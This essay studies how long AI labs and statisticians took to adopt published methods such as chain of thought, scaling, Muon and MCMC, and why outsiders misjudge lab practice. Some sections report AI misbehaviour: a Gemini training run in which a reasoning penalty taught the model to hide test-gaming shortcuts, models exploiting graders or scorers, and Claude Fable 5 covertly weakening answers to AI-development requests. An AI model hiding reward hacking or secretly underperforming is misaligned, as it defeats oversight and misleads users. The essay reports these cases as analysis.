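Several methods that are now standard in AI and statistics were public for years before the people who could have used them started to. An idea's adoption lag is the time between its first public statement or demonstration and its regular use by labs. For the three older methods in the table, regular use means use by statisticians or communications engineers. Some dates are approximate. The last column shows which of the five steps from a good idea to visible use seems to have delayed the method most.

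| Method | First public statement | First convincing evidence | Regular use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2017 in training, July 2020 in prompts | January 2022 | 2023–2024 | Testing |
| Scaling up language models | 2017 | 2020 | 2021–2022 | Testing |
| Muon | October 2024 | February 2025 | From July 2025 | None stands out |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Early 1950s | About 1990 | 1990s | Thinking of it |
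| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1987 | 1992 | After 2010 | Adoption |
| Low-density parity-check codes | 1963 | 1996 | 2000s | Testing |

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the written working that a language model produces before its answer. In July 2020, people trying out OpenAI's new GPT-3 found that it got most multiplication problems wrong when they simply asked for the answer. Some of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a mode that ran on GPT-3, and got the model to solve such problems by writing a scene in which a character worked through them step by step. Gwern describes the discovery in *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) and adds that several other groups later rediscovered it.

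Gwern explains the benefit of writing out the steps with a simple calculation. If a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability P^n. With five steps, a P of 90% gives a 59% chance of a correct answer, and a P of 99% gives 95%. Writing the steps out makes each one easier, which raises P. It also gives the model somewhere to keep intermediate results, since GPT-3 had no working memory apart from the text itself.

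The early demonstrations were rough. In the LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by having one copy pick out the next number while another kept the running total. It still got large sums wrong, and the user almost gave up several times while looking for prompts that worked. A reader who pasted one of the prompts into AI Dungeon got a useless answer. Enthusiasts still shared the advice, and *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, one user's collection of tips, quotes Gwern's suggestion to set out a problem as several steps of reasoning, for example as a dialogue.

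*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google in January 2022, provided controlled evidence. They put eight worked examples in front of each question. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems this way, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained for such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

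The researchers also tried examples with the working placed after the answer, and examples with a row of dots in place of the working. Neither did much better than examples with no working, so the gain came from the written steps and not just from the extra computation.

This experiment required no training and only eight handwritten examples, yet 18 months passed between the players' discovery and a proper test. To explain the delay, the AI company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that for a long time only a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about the idea. One critic replied that people inside labs had discussed the idea many times, that it was the natural thing to try on mathematics problems, and that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit.

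The evidence partly supports the critic. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and often did worse than they had without it. Few organisations had a large enough model in 2020. Written working was also a known idea, since one group had trained a model to produce it in 2017. However, OpenAI did have a large enough model, and its customers were already getting results. We can't tell from the Google paper how much OpenAI missed, because Wei and colleagues apparently tested a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

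Alex Reisner, a writer at The Atlantic, gave gamers on the message board 4chan too much credit when he argued in 2026 that the AI industry was just copying a trick they had invented in 2020. One reason is the 2017 work. Another is that labs needed about two more years to get from a trick in the prompt to a model that reasons at length without being asked.

Part of the obstacle at that stage was that good written working, as Wei and colleagues noted, is much more expensive to collect than plain questions and answers. Researchers got round this by letting models write their own working and keeping the attempts that reached the right answer. Gwern's directory of papers on inner monologue lists one such method, STaR, under 2022. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, training on text that models had produced in this way was standard by 2023. Models specially trained to reason were still new in 2024,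 as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes. OpenAI's o1 came out that year and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

### Scaling up language models

To scale up a language model is to train the same kind of model with more weights, more text and more computing power. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early study of the effect in 2017. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern uses this version of the curve:

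loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give about 1.24.

The formula also shows why a reasonable person could doubt that scaling was worth the money. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only about 10%. People disagreed about whether such small reductions would bring important new abilities, which the curve does not predict. GPT-3, with more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern says the standard language benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect this. Gwern had also thought the benefits were already tailing off.

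Other organisations could have afforded to train GPT-3, which cost roughly $5 million and took only about twice the computation that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind had built years earlier. Gwern's explanation is that the other labs held back because they did not believe in scaling. Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group, wanted results it could soon put into products. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by inventing the right algorithms one at a time, with neuroscience as a guide, and would spend heavily only on an algorithm that had been shown to work. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff, so it could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach and had little to lose by trying another. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, also thought that the ideas had all been available and that the field had lacked data, computing power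 and "conviction".

Gwern's account is an outsider's reading of what the labs published and how they behaved, and Gwern had already come to believe in scaling. Five months after GPT-3, nobody had published another model even a tenth of its size, leaving aside designs that use only some of their weights for each token. Gwern predicted that rivals would be too set in their views to change course until it was too late, which proved too pessimistic.

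*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) lists a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, one from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion, and Google's PaLM with 540 billion. All three came out within two years of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A lab needs months to plan, train and write up such a model, so some labs that seemed reluctant to build one in October 2020 may already have been doing work that outsiders couldn't see.

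Scaling is the clearest case in AI of a belief that kept several rich labs from running a test they could afford. In 2019, none of them was training a language model with 100 billion weights. An outsider could have learned a lot from this about the labs' opinions, but very little about what such a model could do.

### An optimizer from a speedrun

Muon spread much faster. Keller Jordan, who was not working at a large lab, introduced the optimizer in October 2024 while competing in the nanogpt speedrun. By February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used it on a model with 16 billion weights, after adding weight decay and adjusting the step size for different weight matrices. That July the company released Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Using Muon at that size had also required a limit on certain values in the attention step that would otherwise have grown out of control. The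 lab behind GLM-4.5 adopted Muon that year too.

Muon went from a hobby contest to one of the largest openly available models in about nine months, although controlled tests later found only a modest speedup over a well-tuned AdamW. The contest's public score probably helped, because anyone could check it by running the code, so the first evidence did not depend on trusting Jordan. It probably also helped that every lab already has an optimizer, so switching to Muon changes an existing part of training rather than adding a stage. These dates cover only labs that describe their methods.

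### Three methods that waited for decades

The longest lags are in the three examples that Radford Neal gave in his reply to Li.

Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo in the early 1950s. It explores a large set of possibilities by a random walk. From its current position x, the computer proposes a move to some y and makes the move with probability

min(1, p(y) / p(x))

Otherwise the walk stays where it is. If a proposal from x to y is as likely as one from y to x, the walk eventually visits each possibility in proportion to its probability p. The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so nobody has to calculate the total to divide by so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Bayesian statisticians, who use data to revise probabilities, often could not calculate that total.

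Statisticians did not adopt Markov chain Monte Carlo until about 1990, although Biometrika, a leading statistics journal, had published a general version in 1970, and Geoffrey Hinton and other computer scientists were using it in the early 1980s. Even after 1990, statisticians took many years to learn of physicists' improvements to the method, although Radford Neal reviewed them in 1993.

Statisticians were slow to adopt Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists devised in 1987. It uses the slope of the probability surface to make long, directed moves instead of short random ones. Neal began using it on neural networks in 1992 and showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods. He gave talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis, but few other statisticians used it until he wrote another review in 2010. He says he doesn't know why that review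 caught on.

His third example is error-correcting codes. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that there is a maximum rate at which people can send messages reliably over a noisy channel. In 1963 Robert Gallager proposed low-density parity-check codes, which add check digits to a message so that the receiver can find and correct errors. Each check covers only a few digits, which keeps the decoding manageable. For years, textbooks said that no practical code was likely to come close to Shannon's limit. Turbo codes did so in the early 1990s, and in 1996 Neal and David MacKay showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes did too.

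Li guessed that people had not expected these methods to work. Neal disagreed about Markov chain Monte Carlo. It was so obviously worth trying that he doubted anybody had ever thought of using it for Bayesian statistics and then rejected it. Instead, nobody had known both what the physicists' methods could do and what was holding the statisticians back. He thought people did expect little of Gallager's codes, but without good reason, and he compared those people to astronomers who never point a telescope at Saturn because Venus turned out to be dull.

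Neal took part in two of these cases, so he is not a neutral judge of other people's reasons, but his account of the incentives is plausible. A researcher can get several papers out of small variations on a familiar method, and gets less credit for learning another field's tools or extending someone else's idea. Labs have stronger reasons to look outside their own field, but they can't test a connection that none of their staff has made.

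### Ideas that came too early

Some of these lags include years when the method would not have helped much. A lab that tried chain of thought on a model with one billion weights in 2019 would have seen worse answers and dropped the idea, which would have been the right decision for that model. Slow computers also explain part of the wait for Gallager's codes, and perhaps for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can need many thousands of steps. But Neal argues that statisticians could have used the 1950s methods on many of their problems well before 1990.

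Neural networks as a whole may be the largest example. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because its computers were too weak. He expected powerful enough supercomputers to exist before the breakthrough, but thought their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. AI researchers would have to wait until similar power became affordable, which he thought would bring machines to a human level in the 2020s. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares this forecast with the deep learning boom, which began in 2012 when a graduate student trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

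An idea may also be impractical until another idea is discovered. Gwern suggests that older designs would probably have worked in place of the Transformer if somebody had scaled them up, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. But an inefficient design can make the experiment too expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the older LSTM design is hundreds of times less efficient than the Transformer at 2023 computing budgets. If a $5 million training run needed even 200 times as much computation, it would cost $1 billion, and nobody would have paid that in 2016 to test a hunch.

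OpenAI may be a more recent example. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that the company's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which usually means running the same layers several times before the model produces each token. The Universal Transformer, which did much the same, did worse than an ordinary Transformer in the controlled tests of 2021, even after tuning. If the report is right and OpenAI's technique is of this kind, a leading model has adopted an idea that failed a fair test on small models. The report had passed through two other outlets before it reached Slashdot, so this is only a possible case.

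Labs are right to leave an idea alone when it comes too early, but people can later remember that it failed and forget the conditions under which it did. An outsider can guard against this mistake by asking what the idea needs, such as a certain size of model, and when labs first had it. For prompting with worked examples, labs probably first had large enough models around the middle of 2020. About three of the nearly five years between the 2017 work and the Google paper were therefore spent waiting for larger models, and only 18 months look like neglect.

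### Quick adoptions and justified neglect

Labs have adopted many other ideas quickly. Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and within a year and a half OpenAI and Google had built well-known language models on it. Cottier and colleagues trace instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of people's requests and good responses, to an OpenAI paper from 2022. Google and Meta released instruction-tuned versions of their large models that same year.

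*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) offers broader evidence that companies are not generally slow. It searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found that companies published on topics that were becoming popular about two years earlier than universities, on average. It measured this with two words, "adversarial" and "reinforcement", which is a narrow basis for a general claim. Both words were also bound to look like good bets, because the researchers chose topics that had become popular, and publishing on a topic is not the same as using it in a product. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that companies ignore new ideas until academics have proved them.

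Labs have also been right to pass over ideas that attracted a lot of attention. For example, researchers said many new optimizers were much faster than AdamW. Most of the speedup disappeared in controlled tests, so labs that ignored the announcements lost little.

Hinton, by then one of the most famous people in AI, presented capsule networks with two colleagues in 2017 as a better way for a program to recognise how the parts of an object fit together. The press covered them widely and other researchers wrote many papers about them, but no leading language model is known to use them. Someone who dismissed capsule networks in 2019 because labs weren't using them would have been right so far. The method may have been unlucky, since it ran slowly on chips and software built for other designs, but people can say the same of almost any idea that has failed.

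### Why the remembered cases mislead

Nearly all histories of late adoption are about ideas that eventually succeeded. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that labs ignore 1,000 ideas for five years and that 30 of them are good. Ten of the 30 eventually succeed, and people write about those ten. A reader sees ten neglected ideas that all turned out well, even though only 3% of the neglected ideas were good. The other 20 good ideas are missing from the histories because nobody knows yet that they are good. In 1990, Gallager's codes would have been among them. The histories therefore make neglected ideas look better than they are. They also leave out the longest delays, because those ideas still haven't been adopted.

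To learn how common long lags are, we would need a list of good ideas chosen without regard to how quickly labs adopted them. The closest thing is a count by Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They checked which of 26 innovations from a survey of language models appeared in the ten largest publicly documented models as of June 2023. Google originated 14 of the innovations, which appeared 55 times in the ten models. OpenAI's five appeared 19 times and Meta's three appeared 13 times.

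Every innovation on the list had at least one adopter, but on average each appeared in only about four of the ten large models. Some of the gaps have good reasons. Four of the innovations are alternative ways to tell a model the position of each word, and a model normally needs only one. Others came out after some of the models did. Even so, an idea's absence from any one lab's model is weak evidence that the idea is bad.

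PaLM gives an idea of the usual delay. Google released it in 2022 with three of the listed changes to the Transformer: multi-query attention from 2019, SwiGLU from 2020 and rotary position embeddings from 2021. A Google researcher had proposed the first two. These lags of one to three years are much shorter than those in Neal's stories, but long enough to mislead an outsider who expects labs to use a good idea as soon as it is published.

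Cottier and colleagues ask readers to treat the count with particular caution. They describe their choice of innovations, origins and models as somewhat arbitrary, and some of the papers don't make clear whether a model used a given method. They left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because the companies had published too little about them. They also dropped the technique of restarting a training run from a saved copy when the loss suddenly jumps, partly because they suspected that many developers used it without reporting it.

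The list has two further problems as a measure of lags. It contains only ideas that at least one of the ten models used, so it can't be used to work out what share of good ideas, or of all ideas, labs adopt. It also dates each idea by its earliest suitable publication. Chain of thought is therefore dated to 2022, which leaves out the 18 months after the players' discovery. None of the 26 innovations is dated before 2016, partly because of the same rule. Mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of input to a few specialised parts of a model, goes back to 1991, but the list dates it from a 2017 version.

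The share of good ideas that get stuck matters most for old ideas. Suppose that a fraction s of good ideas get stuck indefinitely, as Markov chain Monte Carlo did for nearly 40 years, and that labs take up half of the remaining good ideas every two years. Then

P(still unused after t years, if good) = s + (1 − s) × 0.5^(t/2)

The next table starts from a 10% chance that an idea is good. To keep the sums simple, it assumes that labs never use bad ideas and that outsiders always see what labs use.

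| Years unused | Chance that the idea is good if none get stuck | Chance if one in five gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The two columns are close after two years. After ten, the chance is about seven times as high if one good idea in five gets stuck, and in that case it never falls below about 2.2%, however long the wait. The histories show that some good ideas get stuck, but they can't show whether the share, s, is nearer to 1% or 20%.

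The count of years, t, should also start when labs could first have made the idea work, rather than when somebody first wrote it down. If a method helps only in models ten times larger than any lab has trained, t is still zero.

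## Accounts from inside labs, and what outsiders cannot see

Cottier and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their count of innovations because OpenAI had published too little about it. Anyone who says that no lab uses an idea has the same problem, because a lab may be using the idea without telling anyone or may have tried it years ago and dropped it.

### What labs publish about their methods

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added new companies, which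 may explain part of the fall.

A company could score high on the index without telling outsiders much about its methods. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the index's item-by-item assessment of Google, gives the company a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how site owners can opt out. That information helps site owners but doesn't show how Google chooses its training text from what the crawlers collect.

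The documents that labs release with new models can be just as vague. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but describes them only in general terms. Someone who had proposed such a technique a year earlier could not tell from the card whether Google was using it. Fortune reported that experts also criticised the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 as thin. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model".

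Research papers used to fill some of these gaps. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had tightened its internal approval process. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. Six months is short compared with the one to three years that passed before PaLM used the methods it borrowed, but outsiders never see the papers that are not approved.

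Chinese labs that release their models' weights tend to explain more. DeepSeek's technical reports cover each model's design, number formats and much of its training procedure. The lab even reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Epoch AI uses that figure in an analysis of how far better methods can make up for limited computing power. But DeepSeek noted that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. So although outsiders know a good deal about what went into the model, they know very little about what the lab tested and rejected.

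### How far outsiders misjudged Claude

Outsiders can rarely check their guesses about a lab. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

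Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind on LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 series models. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post about the disclosure, Nesov concluded that several of these models were probably below 10^26. If so, the original guess was at least three times too high. Kaplan said only "most", so larger models such as Fable could still be above 10^26.

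To fit the new figure, Nesov also had to change other guesses. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained these models with 8-bit numbers, partly because Nvidia was designing its next chips to be especially fast at 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, 16-bit seemed more likely. Nesov also halved the estimated amount of text per weight and cut the estimate of weights active at one time from 650 billion to about 450 billion. These revised figures are still guesses. Even a well-informed outsider could not tell which ordinary number format a leading lab was using.

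Outsiders are especially likely to overestimate how much computation a lab used to train a model when the lab has good methods. If a developer gives too few details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the computation from the model's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose training is public. A lab with better methods gets higher scores from the same computation, so the estimate comes out too high. When Epoch AI tested this approach on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the models it lists was for DeepSeek-V2, which is known for its efficient design. The estimate was 4.6 times the true amount.

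Some of what outsiders attribute to computing power is really due to methods. Suppose a model has the abilities that outsiders would expect from 3 × 10^26 operations, but took only 10^26. Then methods and training text that outsiders didn't know about had the same effect as tripling the computation, and outsiders still can't tell which methods these were. Outsiders are not much better at measuring the field as a whole. Published estimates of how quickly methods reduce the computation needed vary from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year, and Epoch AI attributes this wide range mainly to a shortage of good data.

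Kaplan's charts also show how hard it is for outsiders to tell from scores alone which stage of training a lab has changed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had almost the same loss as one another, while their scores rose from 127 to 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

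The loss figures are hard to interpret even now that they are public. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of ability have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, pointed out that the charts also included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. A method first used in one of those models would still have looked unused to Anthropic's customers in December.

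Labs can't see one another's work clearly either. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but has no access to their training figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That belief flatters Anthropic, but McCandlish used the disclosure about Claude's training compute to argue for regulating models trained with 10^25 operations or more, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

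Outsiders could learn a little more if labs reported regularly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The last measure could show how much computing power a lab uses for experiments, but none of the three would show which methods it uses or has rejected.

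### How long a method stays secret

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturing firms how quickly rivals learned what the firms were doing. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he found that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year.

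OpenAI's reasoning models followed a similar timetable. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff thought a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model specially trained to reason, in September 2024. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's release and 14 months after the Reuters report, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a paper on how to train it.

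OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from users, but it announced that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that its results improved when it spent longer thinking. Rivals therefore knew the approach worked and roughly what to try. A better learning rate or a better way of choosing training text gives rivals no such clue, because customers notice only a somewhat better model.

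Mansfield also asked how long methods took to reach rivals. They probably take longer to reach the public, because a researcher who changes jobs can take a method to another lab without anyone else hearing of it. A generous assumption is that half of the methods labs adopt become public within a year, and half of the remainder in each year after that. With the earlier figures for the other steps, seeing no use of a cheap training trick six months after labs would have adopted it lowers the chance that it is good only from 10% to 8.5%. After two years without visible use, the chance is 5.9%.

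### How researchers decide what to try

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is a detailed first-hand account of how one lab picks its ideas. He spent just over a year at OpenAI and helped build Codex, its coding agent. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined when a project showed promise, as Gizmodo also reported. OpenAI had three or four separate Codex prototypes before it decided to launch one.

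Ideas about training went through a similar process. French-Owen wrote that most begin as small experiments and that promising ones go into a bigger run. The experiments change the mix of training data as well as the algorithms. The programmer Willison (2025) singled out French-Owen's passage as a rare look at this process.

An arrangement like this should be good at finding ideas, because a researcher doesn't have to persuade a committee before trying one. But French-Owen added that if researchers consider a problem boring or already solved, probably nobody will work on it. That suggests a lab is most likely to miss good ideas about problems like these. Much of what Karpathy's agent found in his training code was dull work of this kind.

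Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that the success of scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. If he is right, the labs' decisions are far from independent. He also argued that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computers, since no experiment in the original Transformer paper had used more than 64 chips.

John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that with full hindsight a few people could have built something close to the first ChatGPT in 2018 or 2019. His estimate suggests that labs left a very valuable combination of ideas unused for about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But the estimate depends heavily on hindsight, because a team in 2018 would have had to pick the right few ideas out of all those available, and most of the others would have failed.

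Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described a more careful process, in which a lab runs many experiments before an expensive pretraining run because "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Transformer newsletter article that quotes him, also gives an example of how labs' methods may differ. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that it lacked improvements that other labs had already made.

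All of these witnesses have interests or blind spots. Former employees may bear grudges, though Tangermann's *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside* quotes French-Owen as writing that there "wasn't any personal drama" behind his departure. A more serious limit on his evidence is that he worked mainly on a product, so he had a less direct view of how large models are trained. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has less computing power than the biggest labs, so it suits him to say that ideas are the scarce resource. Douglas and Kaplan have reason to make their employer look careful and efficient.

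Even perfectly honest anecdotes can't show what share of ideas labs test. French-Owen could count the prototypes of Codex, but no lab has published how many ideas its researchers propose in a year, how many they test and how many they drop. His account makes it more believable that dull ideas get neglected, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the chance that a lab tests a dull idea is closer to 0.8 or 0.3.

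### A penalty that Google applied by accident

Labs can also make mistakes in the experiments they do run. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for such behavior to the model's chain of thought during one training run.

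The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had trained the model not to mention some of its shortcuts. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An outsider who knew that policy would have said that Google didn't use such penalties, which would have been wrong for this run. The episode also shows how a lab could misjudge a method. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement and might have recommended the penalty for the next model.

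Google noticed this mistake and published it. An error that makes a good idea fail its test is harder to catch, because most new ideas fail anyway and researchers have little reason to search the code for a fault. The lab then counts the idea as one it has tried.

### What "we tried it" settles

When someone at a lab answers a proposal with "we tried it", that is usually better evidence than non-use, because outsiders no longer have to assume that the lab tested the idea. How much better depends on the test. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being good, and a bad idea has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If a good idea would pass 80% of the time, a failed test lowers the idea's chance of being good from 10% to 2.2%. If the test was so small or badly tuned that a good idea would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to just 7.4%. This is weaker evidence than the non-use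 of an easy-to-try, highly visible trick, which lowered the chance to 4.9%.

A failure in a small model is weak evidence against an idea whose benefits grow with scale, as the Transformer's did. The result also depends on what the lab measured. Epoch AI attributes no training gain to multi-query attention, yet Google used it in PaLM because it makes a finished model cheaper to run. A researcher who had tested only whether it reduced training costs could truthfully say that it didn't help.

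Poor tuning can also make a good idea perform badly in tests, as probably happened when Prime Intellect's agents first dropped the optimizer SOAP. The lab may also have tested a simpler version of the idea than the one under discussion, as Tencent's researchers did with hyper-connections.

It also matters when a lab tested an idea. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a system in which AI agents practised using a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. Karpathy, who worked on such agents at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the project had come far too early. The agents acted almost at random and rarely earned a reward, so they had little to learn from. Later computer-using agents worked much better because they started from a language model that could already interpret what was on the screen. In 2020 somebody at OpenAI could truthfully have said "we tried it" about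 such agents, but that would have been a poor reason to give up on them.

Employers also limit what employees can say. People who know that their lab depends on a method that works usually aren't free to say so. An outsider who asks about several ideas may therefore hear about the failures and get no answer about the successes, which makes the lab's experience with new ideas sound worse than it was.

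DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how much more useful a detailed answer can be, because it explains why two methods failed. One used a second model to score each step of a chain of thought. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer. The other was a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go programs, which worked poorly because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek added that these failures did not mean the methods could never produce good reasoning models. Someone with a new way of scoring steps can check whether it avoids the problems DeepSeek reported.

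## Safety methods: what labs took up and what they left

A lab may leave a good safety idea unused because much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who don't pay the lab. In the earlier made-up example, learning that labs didn't use a costly safety measure lowered the chance that it was good only slightly, from 10% to 9.8%. Since 2025, labs have said enough about a few safety methods to compare that example with real cases of adoption.

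### Customers who want reliable models

Some people think the argument that labs would already use a good idea applies to safety too, because labs can sell safety. Their thesis, called "alignment by default market", is that companies competing to build useful and reliable products will end up solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, without new laws or special coordination. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email does not want an agent that lies or exceeds its instructions, so it already pays for much of what alignment researchers want. Lab employees also have a personal motive, since a dangerous system would endanger them too. If the thesis is right, a lab has nearly as much reason to adopt a good safety idea as to adopt a faster optimizer.

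OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, gives the thesis some support. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. Most of the feedback was negative. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritise this in later releases.

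But OpenAI released the model anyway, and a model can be pleasant to use without being safe. Customers complain about the faults they notice, and they suffer when a model misreads their instructions. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on strangers.

Customers can also push a lab away from a safety measure. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that describes the model and its testing, that the model would identify requests for help with developing leading AI models and give less effective answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a huge outcry, after which Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The complaint was fair, because a hidden safeguard could have spoiled legitimate research. But the change shows only that customers hated the hidden safeguard, not whether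 it would have slowed down anyone dangerous.

Even if the market thesis is largely right, it adds little to the argument from non-use. Suppose that, for the costly safety measure from the earlier example, customer demand raises the chance that a lab tests it from 0.3 to 0.8 and the chance that the lab adopts it from 0.4 to 0.9. Non-use then lowers the probability that the measure is good from 10% to 8.7%. The drop is small because demand does not help the lab tell which safety measures work or help outsiders see which ones it uses.

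### Room for only a few ideas

Another defence of the labs is that they have too many safety ideas to choose from. A 2023 proposal would have put language-model agents' plans through an internal review before the agents acted on them. Its author expected the big labs to adopt any alignment method that cost little and was more reliable than their own.

In a reply to the proposal, one critic called this unrealistic. The critic argued that anyone can list plenty of ideas for aligning language models, such as choosing the training text more carefully, collecting feedback during pretraining, or having models debate one another. Each idea added to a product uses computing power, slows answers and may need its own team. A lab's own researchers already compete to get their ideas into the product, the critic said, and no idea is so much better than the others that managers would have to take it. The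 critic asked whether a lab should implement 5 of these ideas or 50. The proposal's author answered that some ideas are clearly better suited than others to the systems labs are building.

The reply gives a good reason not to blame labs for passing over a proposal, and it also makes non-use weaker evidence that the proposal would fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people propose 500 safety ideas, 50 of them good, and a lab has room for five. Even if the lab picks five good ones, 45 of the remaining 495 are good too. An unused idea therefore has a 9.1% chance of being good, compared with 10% before the lab chose. If the lab is also skilled at ranking ideas, an unused idea is probably not among the very best. That matters to a manager who can adopt only one more idea, but much less to a researcher who wants to know whether the idea works.

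### Teaching good behaviour through documents

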